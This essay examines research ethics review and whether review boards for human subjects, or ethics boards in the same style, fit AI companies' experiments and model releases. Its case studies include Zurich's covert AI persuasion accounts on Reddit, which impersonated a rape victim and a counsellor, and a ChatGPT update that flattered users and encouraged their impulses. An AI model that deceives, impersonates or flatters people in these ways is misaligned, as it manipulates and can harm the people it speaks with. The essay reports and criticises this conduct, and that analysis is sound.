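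That is a reasonable guess, but boards were not the only thing that changed. Doctors also came to accept informed consent as a duty, and patients became more willing to sue. The abuses have not ended, either. *The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* (Elliott and Wilson, 2025) describes trials in Minneapolis in which emergency crews injected agitated people with a sedative, often without the patients' consent and at the urging of police. In one trial, nearly 40% of those who received ketamine needed a breathing tube. The public learned of the trials from a newspaper, as it had with Tuskegee.

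The older cases justify some outside check on dangerous research, particularly research on people who cannot easily refuse. They do much less to justify reviewing historians' interviews or hand-washing checklists.

### How to find out

Measuring what boards prevent would require knowing what would have happened without them. GAO notes that sponsors, institutions and researchers also protect participants, which makes the boards' contribution hard to isolate. Counting reported injuries could make careful boards look worse, because they hear about more injuries.

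It can also be hard to tell whether a bad outcome was a failure of review. In the SUPPORT trial, 22 American sites assigned premature infants to higher or lower oxygen levels, both within professional guidelines. The lower level reduced a blinding eye disease, but more of the infants assigned to it died. OHRP concluded in 2013 that the consent forms had omitted foreseeable risks. It then paused enforcement while it developed guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and it had not finished by January 2023. Doctors were already using oxygen levels across this range, so the infants would not necessarily have been safer outside the trial. The results also led paediatricians to recommend higher levels.

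Serious harm is also rare, so a direct test would have to be very large. Suppose one participant in 10,000 suffered a serious preventable injury without review, and review halved that rate. A trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. It would need even more if it randomized whole institutions, because people at the same institution tend to have similar outcomes.

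A more practical trial would leave dangerous studies under full review and test alternatives for the rest. Some universities, chosen at random, would keep the present system for low-risk studies. Others would let researchers register such studies and start at once, with random audits afterwards. The assignment would have to cover whole universities and last several years, because deterrence works only if researchers know the rules when they design their studies. An outside team that did not know which system each university used would contact participants directly and ask about injuries, distress and whether they had understood the risks. It would also record how long each study took to start and how many researchers gave up. Detecting common problems takes far fewer participants than detecting rare injuries. If review cut the share of people who misunderstood a study's main risk from 20%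 to 15%, a trial with about 900 people in each group could detect the difference, before allowing for similarity among participants at the same university.

Researchers could not ethically remove review from high-risk trials to measure whether more people are harmed, but they could send many boards realistic plans with known flaws and count how many each board caught. GAO suggested this option, which would be a larger version of its own undercover test. Researchers could also give independent experts the original and approved versions of real studies, without saying which was which, and ask them to estimate the danger of each. Neither method would measure deterrence, but both would show whether review makes a dangerous plan safer.

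## When do AI companies need independent review to study people?

An AI company in the United States can usually run experiments on its users without approval from a review board. If it pays for its own tests of a general-purpose chatbot, neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules apply. Some companies seek review anyway, often because they are working with a university that requires it.

### Four questions

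Whether American law requires review depends on four questions. If the answer to either of the first two is no, it doesn't. If both answers are yes, the rules cover the study if the answer to either of the last two is also yes, although the study may still qualify for an exemption.

| Question | What counts as yes | How a company's test can fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | A systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge | The company only wants to know which version of its product works better |
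| Does it involve a human subject? | Researchers gather information about living people by dealing with them, or use identifiable private information | The company analyses records that nobody can readily trace to a person |
| Is it federally funded, or a trial of a product the FDA regulates? | A federal grant, or a chatbot offered as a treatment for depression | The company pays, and the chatbot has no medical purpose |
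| Does a state law extend the federal rules? | Maryland applies them to all research on people | The state has no such law |

Suppose a company gives half its users a chatbot with a warmer tone for a month and counts how many keep coming back. This is an A/B test, which companies use constantly to compare two versions of a product. Under the first question, it does not require independent review, because the company wants to improve its own chatbot rather than add to general knowledge. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for review boards from a research-policy centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, explains that work to improve local processes is not typically research, but may become so if the team means to apply the lessons more broadly.

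The first question does not account for how dangerous a project is. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes a widely used algorithm that identified patients with complex health needs but underestimated the needs of Black patients. No board reviewed it, because hospitals were using it to manage cases. Phoebe Friesen, a bioethicist at McGill University, and her colleagues recommend using risk and uncertainty to decide what needs review instead, which would require changing the regulations.

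The definition also gives companies a reason to keep their results secret. Publishing a test in a journal makes it look like research, when the company could otherwise plausibly say that it was only testing a product.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in the News Feed, its main page of friends' posts. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups had posts hidden at random.

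Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The average differences were tiny, but the researchers counted words rather than examining individuals, so they could not tell whether the change had hurt anyone who was already depressed.

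The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. That policy did not describe this experiment or its risks, or give users a way to withdraw.

The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) compares conflicting accounts of what Cornell's review board did. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, said the authors had told her the board approved the study, treating the data as a pre-existing dataset. She decided the journal should not second-guess the board. But Cornell said its board had concluded no review was required, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and Hancock had seen only results. The paper credited all three authors with designing the research, but Cornell described the two academics' early role as "initial discussions".

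Cornell's reading of the rules was probably right. VentureBeat's *Cornell University we didn't review Facebook's mood manipulation experiment* reports that Michelle Meyer, a professor who studies research ethics, agreed that federal policy did not require the board to review the study. A university's duty to review a study generally depends on whether its staff interact with the subjects or obtain identifiable information about them, so academics can help plan and interpret an experiment without board review.

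The journal's policy required authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014, more than two years after the experiment ended, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published a warning about the paper, titled *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule, but worried that it had not fully respected consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook apologized that October, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Facebook Offers Apology Following News Feed Study Involving Cornell Professor* (2014).

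### Can a state close the gap?

Maryland passed its law in 2002, the year after Ellen Roche died at Johns Hopkins. The law, reproduced in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* (2025), requires all research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, whoever pays for it. Unlike the federal rule, it also requires a review board to show its meeting minutes to anyone within 30 days of a request, after removing confidential material. The state's attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful research unless a federal agency has decided that the matter does not warrant investigation.

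According to MediaPost, University of Maryland law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to the attorney general in 2014 that Facebook had broken the law and so had the dating site OkCupid, which had deliberately misled users about how compatible they were with potential dates. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that this reading of the law would put companies in many industries at risk of breaking it whenever they ran an experiment.

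That objection is too broad, because Maryland copied the federal definition of research along with the rest of the rules. A private test of two button colours would fall outside that definition, but a published experiment on users' emotions is much harder to exclude. A company could also argue that research is not "conducted in Maryland" merely because some of the users live there, and no court appears to have settled the point. Maryland's law is a legal risk for an AI company that publishes studies of its users, but only if an attorney general chooses to act.

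### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A committee examined the University of Zurich's study of AI persuasion, but it could only give advice. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's mind, that person awards it a "delta".

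The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the software assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- a generic reply, for which the AI models saw only the post;
- a personalized reply, for which another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments;
- a reply in the forum's own style, from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

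For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, chose one in a knockout contest and published it after a delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but some accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the model's prompt for inferring personal details included a false statement that the users had given informed consent.

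Personalized replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and replies in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The team replied to 1,061 posts but excluded 583 of them, more than half, because they were later deleted. A delta also records only what someone conceded at the time. And because some accounts invented life stories, the study can't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the lies.

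The draft said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told participants nothing until the experiment was over, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. According to the forum's moderators, they also switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee. The Common Rule would have required approval before such a change.

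The committee's advice was not legally binding. Swiss law requires a committee to authorize research on health, but not a study of political argument.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

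The researchers defended the study by saying that telling people about the AI would have made it impossible, and that members of this forum ask to have their views challenged. But members had asked for arguments from people, under rules that excluded bots. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the study had damaged the forum itself, because members may no longer trust that they are debating with a person. The bioethicist Samia Hurst argued in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks.

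Later experiments also make the deception look less necessary, because they tested AI persuasion without sending bots into a community that had banned them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched AI systems against professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations, and the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla tested hidden persuasion by giving some of his 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

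### What AI companies do now

AI companies now study people in several ways, and a review board's involvement depends more on who runs the study than on how risky it is.

In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional reliance in a two-part project. In one part, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks in a randomized trial. In the other, OpenAI used software to search more than three million real conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed over 4,000 users. The review board approval that the researchers reported was for the trial. This division follows the rules fairly closely, since the trial changed what people did, while the software mostly analyzed what they had already written. But private conversations can reveal more about a person than a trial does, and users had not written them for researchers.

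Companies also try new models on live users before a full release. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it to everyone. The update flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. It later acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. No American rule required a board to review the test, although the possible harm was much the same as in the MIT trial. A board might also have missed the problem, but it would at least have asked what OpenAI was measuring besides whether people liked the model.

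Other trials test whether a model helps people without expert training do something dangerous, such as plan a biological attack. Researchers typically give one group internet access and another both internet access and the model, then have experts grade the plans. Anthropic reported a trial of this kind in 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4 but did not mention a review board in its published account. The participants themselves face little danger. The main worry is what one of them, or someone who obtained the plans, might do later, and security specialists are better placed than an ordinary review board to assess that. A board could still usefully check what participants had agreed to and whether the material might distress them.

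Companies can answer some questions without experimenting on people. OpenAI has tested how persuasive its models are on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, and the forum's moderators compared this favourably with the Zurich team's approach. Such a test could still involve human subjects if the posts were private and identifiable, but posts on a public forum are usually not private in the legal sense. The MRCT Center's framework suggests a stricter ethical test based on whether people understood how others might reuse their posts.

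### Are data workers human subjects?

AI companies pay many people to write example answers, rate a model's replies and label harmful text. These people are human subjects only if researchers are gathering information about them. A worker who marks a reply as rude gives information about the reply, so many researchers treat such workers as staff rather than subjects.

The work often yields information about both a model's answers and the workers who rank them. When OpenAI trained an early model to follow instructions, it hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The researchers also measured how often the contractors agreed with one another, and surveyed some of them about their age, nationality and education.

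In *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022), Kaushik, Lipton and London found that institutions had conflicting policies, with some treating all crowdworkers as human subjects and others almost none. They also identified a loophole. One team can collect ratings for a dataset without review if it asks nothing about the raters. A second team can then use the published data to study the raters, also without review if nobody can identify them. A single team that planned both steps might have needed a board's approval.

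Those who favour treating data workers as research subjects point out that the work can harm them. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an OpenAI contractor, took home less than $2 an hour for labelling graphic descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. One man said he had recurring visions after reading one passage. A review board would have asked whether workers were warned about the material, offered counselling and free to stop.

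The case against treating data workers as human subjects is that these are mainly employment problems. A consent form that allows workers to stop does not make them much freer to do so if they need the income, and a review board has no power over wages. Boards would also have to review a vast amount of harmless labelling. Workers should probably count as human subjects only when researchers study their reactions, characteristics or judgement. But calling the Kenyan workers human subjects would not have brought their work under the Common Rule, because OpenAI was paying for it. The dispute matters most in universities, and a company's data workers depend mainly on labour law and their contracts for protection.

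### Matching review to the stage of development

For AI research that does reach a review board, the newest guidance bases the level of scrutiny on how close the system is to affecting people. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the board concentrates on |
|---|---|---|
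| 1. Discovery | The system learns from existing data and affects nobody | Where the data came from, whether people consented, whom it represents |
| 2. Validation | People examine the system's outputs but may not act on them | Accuracy, bias, and barriers that keep outputs out of real decisions |
| 3. Deployment | The outputs influence real decisions | Direct harm, the ability to override the system, monitoring, and a plan for turning it off |

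For example, a university might train a model on old student records to predict who will struggle. In the second stage, advisers could judge whether its predictions for past students made sense, but could not use them to advise anyone. An adviser could not contact a current student because of a prediction until the third stage. If researchers deceive people at that stage, they must tell them afterwards.

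The MRCT Center's framework begins with whether the work is research on human subjects, then uses the same stages under slightly different names. It also covers whether a system is "locked" or keeps learning, because participants may end up using a different version from the one a board approved. The centre wrote the framework with WCG, a commercial review company, and the task force included staff of Microsoft and Google DeepMind. These staff brought useful technical knowledge, but their employers have an interest in how much review such work receives.

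The University of Washington began using the approach in August 2025 for studies led by its medical school's researchers that use its medical system's patients or data. Its board reviews one stage at a time, so a team must apply again or amend its application before moving to the next. The first two stages usually qualify for expedited review, and the third is more likely to go to the full board. The university also widened its interpretation of "human subject" to cover some research on data stripped of names, because AI may make it possible to work out whose data it is. This closes part of the gap at the second question, but only for the university's own researchers.

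Eto and colleagues count at least 21 institutions that have adopted or adapted their framework. Their evidence that it works is mainly comments from reviewers who felt more confident. They criticize an earlier pilot at the Department of Veterans Affairs for measuring reviewers' attitudes rather than whether participants were better protected, and the same criticism applies to their evidence.

The stages are better suited to a hospital that builds a tool slowly than to a company that updates a chatbot every few weeks. They also end when a system leaves the research setting, which is when most commercial use begins. From then on, Eto and colleagues assign responsibility to whoever governs the system at the institution using it, and the review board has no further role.

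### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its rules according to what a system is for, rather than whether a test counts as research. Article 60 covers companies that test certain high-risk systems on people in real conditions before the systems go on the market, outside the supervised test schemes that the Act calls sandboxes. High-risk uses include hiring, grading students, assessing credit and policing.

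The company must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An American review board's silence never counts as approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company must also report serious incidents, and the authority can inspect without notice.

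Under Article 61, the company must tell people the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration before it begins, along with any inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. People must agree freely, and the company must record their consent and give them a copy. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

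Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. The EU agreed that year to postpone the main duties on makers of the listed high-risk systems until December 2027, but the delay does not cover these two articles. The articles do not replace any ethics review that other laws require. A regulator approves each plan, rather than an independent committee of scientists and members of the public.

The Act's list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so a company that wanted to sell the minimum-wage chatbot to referendum campaigns in Europe would need approval and consent before testing it on real voters. Articles 60 and 61 would not ordinarily require either for a test of whether a warmer general-purpose chatbot keeps people talking for longer, because that use is not on the list.

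## Has the review-board model worked for AI itself?

Advance review has improved some AI projects, but hardly any reviewers have had the power to refuse one. Under the proposed model, a risky AI project or the release of a model would need a board's approval, as a study needs an IRB's. The board could also consider matters that IRBs leave out, such as long-range effects on society. Stanford University has come closest to this by withholding grants until researchers complete a review. China has made ethics committees compulsory for some AI work. With one partial exception, the best-known Western companies to try the idea have appointed advisers they could ignore.

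### A design borrowed from biosafety

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) describes how such a board could work, which earlier calls for one had left open. Sara Jordan taught public administration at Virginia Tech, and the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, published the paper. She based much of her design on institutional biosafety committees, which review experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have cut and joined in the laboratory. In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in some of this work because they feared what altered organisms might do. Biosafety committees therefore assess how dangerous an organism is and whether the laboratory can contain it. They protect neighbours who have not consented to the research, which makes them a better model than IRBs for a technology that can harm bystanders.

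Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups, and Jordan proposed doing the same with AI systems.

| Group | Possible harm to people or animals | Jordan's example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A game that adjusts to the player | The team notifies a local committee |
| 2 | Limited, if nobody takes precautions in time | A diagnostic tool that erodes doctors' own skill | The local committee must approve |
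| 3 | Significant, so countermeasures should be developed alongside | A robot that forms emotional bonds | Local and federal committees |
| 4 | Irreparable, with countermeasures a distant prospect | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | Local and federal committees |

The local committee would have at least seven members, including AI experts and someone from outside the institution. A named official would accept responsibility for the institution's duties, and a public registry would list the projects. One member would eventually speak for the AI systems, much as veterinarians on animal research committees speak for the animals. The federal committee would also examine any system a team wanted to deploy without a reliable off switch.

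The risk groups are the weakest part of the design. A biologist can usually look up a microbe's group before starting work, but a single language model can run a game, suggest a diagnosis and act as someone's companion. A committee could rate the model by its most dangerous use, which would send nearly every leading model to the federal committee. Or it could rate each use separately, but the developer can't list every use in advance.

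The precedent for the federal tier was a National Institutes of Health committee that held public hearings on individual DNA projects. In April 2019, six months before Jordan's design appeared, the agency turned the committee into a forum for broader discussion. Congress would have had to authorize an AI equivalent, and it has not. Jordan left open who should be punished if an approved project does harm and who should review projects that cross national borders.

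### Stanford makes grants wait for review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review started in 2020 without any new law. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021, *ESR*), who designed and ran it, had noticed that most AI research at the university never went before the IRB but that AI researchers often needed funding. They persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) not to release grants until applicants had been through a review.

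Each applicant writes a short statement about the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to argue that the risks were unlikely, so the organizers began asking what applicants would do about them. In the first year, HAI judged proposals on their merits and sent the ones it wanted to fund to a panel of professors. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different discipline, and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals. Its chairs then either recommended funding or sent the researchers questions and negotiated until the chairs were satisfied. HAI still made the final funding decision.

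The panel handled 41 proposals in that year and sent back 16, including all six of the large ones. It eventually supported every proposal.

Some of the resulting promises were more useful than others. A team building AI tutors agreed to design them for use with a teacher in the room, which directly addressed the panel's worry about replacing teachers. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, and the panel asked how it would stop employers from using the technology to spy on staff. The team's answer covered data protection but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel settled for a commitment to explain the privacy features and why they mattered in every paper, which would not restrain a company that built a version without them.

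Researchers on 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All of them were willing to go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced their project's design. *Ethics and society review*, the published version of the paper, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure, so the true share could easily be below half. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a specific change they had made. One engineering team studying buildings that respond to occupants' well-being made privacy its leading research question.

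These opinions come from people who had just received grants, a few of whom had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of anyone's attitudes beforehand. Nobody has checked whether the reviewed projects did less harm than others.

The survey does contain one good argument for compulsory review. Among researchers whose projects the panel cleared at once, 37% would submit to another review only if they had to. Many of them would probably not have used a voluntary service, and in 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel found risks that the researchers had not mentioned.

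The programme has lasted, and in a submission to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) counted more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and over $67 million in research funds. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team was building software to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realized that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards. The researchers found existing guidance inadequate and came back for help, so the panel began developing a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. If no feasible safeguard is good enough, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks, but the submission does not include a count of such cases.

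Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still required the statement from all applicants for grants of up to $75,000 and listed the panel's recommendations as one of seven selection criteria. The Stanford Daily reported that researchers outside the grant programme had also asked for reviews.

The panel can withhold only one source of funding, so a team that disliked its advice could look for money elsewhere. Its founders also don't want it to act like an IRB. Margaret Levi, one of the founders, explained in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that the panel raises questions but researchers ultimately make the decisions. The review is compulsory, but it is closer to coaching than to a veto. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie a similar review to something its teams need, such as permission to hire. For a company training large models, access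 to computing power would probably work better.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, and abolished it on April 4. Google's chief legal officer named eight members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former diplomat, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). They were to meet four times that year to consider difficult issues such as facial recognition.

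The council would have reported on whether projects broke Google's published AI principles but could not have vetoed them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an "AI council" to head off controversy* (2019). Walker thought its reports would "help keep us honest".

Critics immediately objected to two of the members. Kay Coles James ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and opponents accused her of hostility to gay and transgender people. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which made her an awkward choice because Google employees had protested against their employer's work on drone imagery for the American military. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition to remove James, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019), and another member resigned. Google ended the council before it met, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

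Bryson, a computer scientist on the council, argued that its members knew things Google did not and would have said exactly what they thought (Bryson, 2019). That may be true, but Google would not have been obliged to follow their advice. Because the council never gave any advice, its collapse is poor evidence about whether advice works. The collapse does suggest that Google's employees had more power over the company than the council would have had.

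### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, listened to its ethics board for several years. In 2019 it followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition in its cameras. It also accepted the board's objection to software that collected data from social media.

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it wanted to arm drones with Tasers. After more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 in May 2022 against even a limited trial with police, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board. Its *Project ION Key Takeaways* says the majority acknowledged Axon's willingness to add meaningful safeguards but thought it irresponsible to deploy the weapon because some police agencies fail to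 enforce their own policies.

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced that it would develop the drones anyway and place them in schools and other likely targets. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to fire sprinklers. The board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), and the new plan added constant live surveillance.

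Nine members resigned on June 6, and Axon halted the project. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, the board's chair, Barry Friedman, accused Smith of "jumping over the head of the board". Smith replied that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

The board had no formal power to stop a product, and its advice worked only while Axon's management was willing to take it. The resignations and the publicity around them probably did more to halt the drone than the vote did, but members can resign only once. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, report that Axon set up a new council later in 2022 to give feedback on a limited number of products. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

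### DeepMind's ethics board and health panel

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the board's membership or decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met, refused anything, or given good advice. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence.

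DeepMind's health panel was much more open. DeepMind had developed an app that warned hospital doctors about kidney injury, and had received the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust. In 2016 it appointed a group of unpaid outside experts to examine its health work. They could ask for documents, commission their own investigations and publish criticism, but they could not stop the app. The trust had already handed over the records by the time they were appointed, and in 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the arrangement had broken the law.

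The panel published two annual reports, and the second questioned DeepMind's relationship with its parent company. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google, and the panel ended. Its members could criticize DeepMind freely, but the panel's existence depended on how the company was organized.

DeepMind also created an internal review committee to oversee its human rights policy. Schuett and colleagues found that by 2023 this committee had played a key role in decisions about releasing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its members were employees, so they could see the work early, but management could disband the committee at any time.

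### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has agreed to obey some of its Oversight Board's decisions. The board hears disputes about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and it can order Meta to restore or remove a post. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other AI company's ethics board that could make binding decisions.

The board's best-known case shows how far that power goes. In May 2021, it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the company could not leave it indefinite. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

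The board's advice on general policy does not bind Meta. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its usual procedure, but it could not reverse them. The board can rule on an AI-generated image that somebody posts, but it cannot stop Meta from releasing the model that made it.

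The board has probably lasted partly because its remit is so narrow. Restoring one post has very little effect on Meta's business, and the board takes the blame for some decisions that would be unpopular either way. Delaying a major AI model would affect the business far more, and Meta has not offered the board that power.

### Five choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices. Their advice comes from reasoning and a handful of cases, because there have been too few boards to compare results. The three bodies with the clearest published rules differed on all five choices.

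| Choice | Google's council | Axon's first board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Compare projects with Google's AI principles | Advise on policing products | Decide disputes over posts |
| Legal structure | Outside advisers | Outside advisers, with staff from a university centre | A separate company, owned through a trust |
| Membership | Eight people chosen by Google | First members chosen by Axon | 22 people, the first chosen through a special committee |
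| Decisions | Reports | Advisory votes | Binding rulings on posts |
| Resources | Four meetings planned | $5,000 a year per member, plus $5,000 a meeting | About $20 million a year |

A board's responsibilities might include advising the directors, overseeing releases, helping to assess risks, checking how the company manages them, interpreting its principles or receiving complaints from whistleblowers. Axon's case suggests that they should cover changes of use as well as new products. Its board had studied a drone for police, and Axon then announced one for schools. An IRB would have had to approve that change first.

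An internal review board can get information more easily than an external one, but management can close it. If the board is a separate legal entity, the company can promise by contract to obey it, and a court can enforce that promise. Appointing outsiders does not by itself make a board's decisions binding, as DeepMind's health panel found. Even with a contract, the worst the company faces for disobeying the board is a claim for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement.

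Google's council failed over its membership before its other design choices could matter. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a committee with the time and expertise choose the first members, who could then choose their successors. They also argue that nobody should be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions. Neither rule would settle the argument over James's appointment. A board that excludes conservatives will not represent the public very well, but a board will struggle to get employees' cooperation if they regard it as hostile to their colleagues.

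Procedure can matter as much as formal power. Axon's board had only two scheduled meetings a year, and Axon announced the school drones nine days after the shooting. A board needs to be able to call emergency meetings itself, with a rule that the company must wait for the result. If the board's decisions are only advisory, publishing them at least makes them harder to ignore. A company could also keep the power to override the board but make it hard to use, for example by requiring its directors to reach the same voting majority as the ethics board.

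Board members who depend on a company for money may hesitate to annoy it. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and pays several years in advance, which makes it harder to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget, although Meta also appoints the trustees. Time is just as important. Members of Meta's board work part-time for reported six-figure pay, whereas a board that met only a few times a year would hardly have time to examine a complicated model.

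A well-resourced board could still do some harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it for them.

### Is releasing a model like running a study?

Some critics would say that better design cannot fix these boards, because the comparison with research ethics is wrong. An IRB approves a study that has a written plan, a limited number of participants and usually an end date. An AI model may have millions of users, who find uses for it that its developers never imagined, and the company may change it every few weeks. The Stanford reviewers advise judging a technology in the setting where people will use it, which is difficult when that setting could be almost anything.

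A board could make a release more like a study by approving it in steps and requiring another review after a major change. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, when it released smaller versions first and watched for misuse before releasing larger ones. A company can also keep a model on its own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so that it can cut off access if something goes wrong. Approval in steps doesn't work for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, are available to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

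Consent is a harder problem. If someone plans a fraud with a chatbot, the victim has not agreed to anything and has no way to withdraw. A board that relied on users' consent would protect users rather than the people they harm.

Biosafety committees show that review can work without the consent of everyone at risk, but they rely on containment. They are therefore a good model for reviewing a company's internal tests of a dangerous system, but a poor one for reviewing its release to the public. A board deciding on a release would have to weigh the public's safety on its behalf, so it should probably include members of the public. Bernstein and colleagues call the lack of community members in their own process an obvious limitation.

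An AI board would also lack agreed standards. IRBs apply the Belmont principles and a fixed list of criteria, while companies and other organizations have published dozens of competing sets of AI principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable. Jordan wanted an AI equivalent of *The Belmont Report* for this reason. But research committees were working for more than a decade before that report appeared, and Stanford's panel has built up a list of common risks from its own cases. Agreement on standards would take a long time. Copying IRBs closely would also be risky, since nobody has measured how much harm they prevent.

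Competition may be the most serious difficulty for companies. A company that waits for its own ethics board may lose customers to a rival that has none, whereas a university team loses little to other American universities by waiting for its IRB, because they generally have to wait too. If the company's rival releases a similar model, the public faces the danger anyway. Schuett and colleagues cite a report that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

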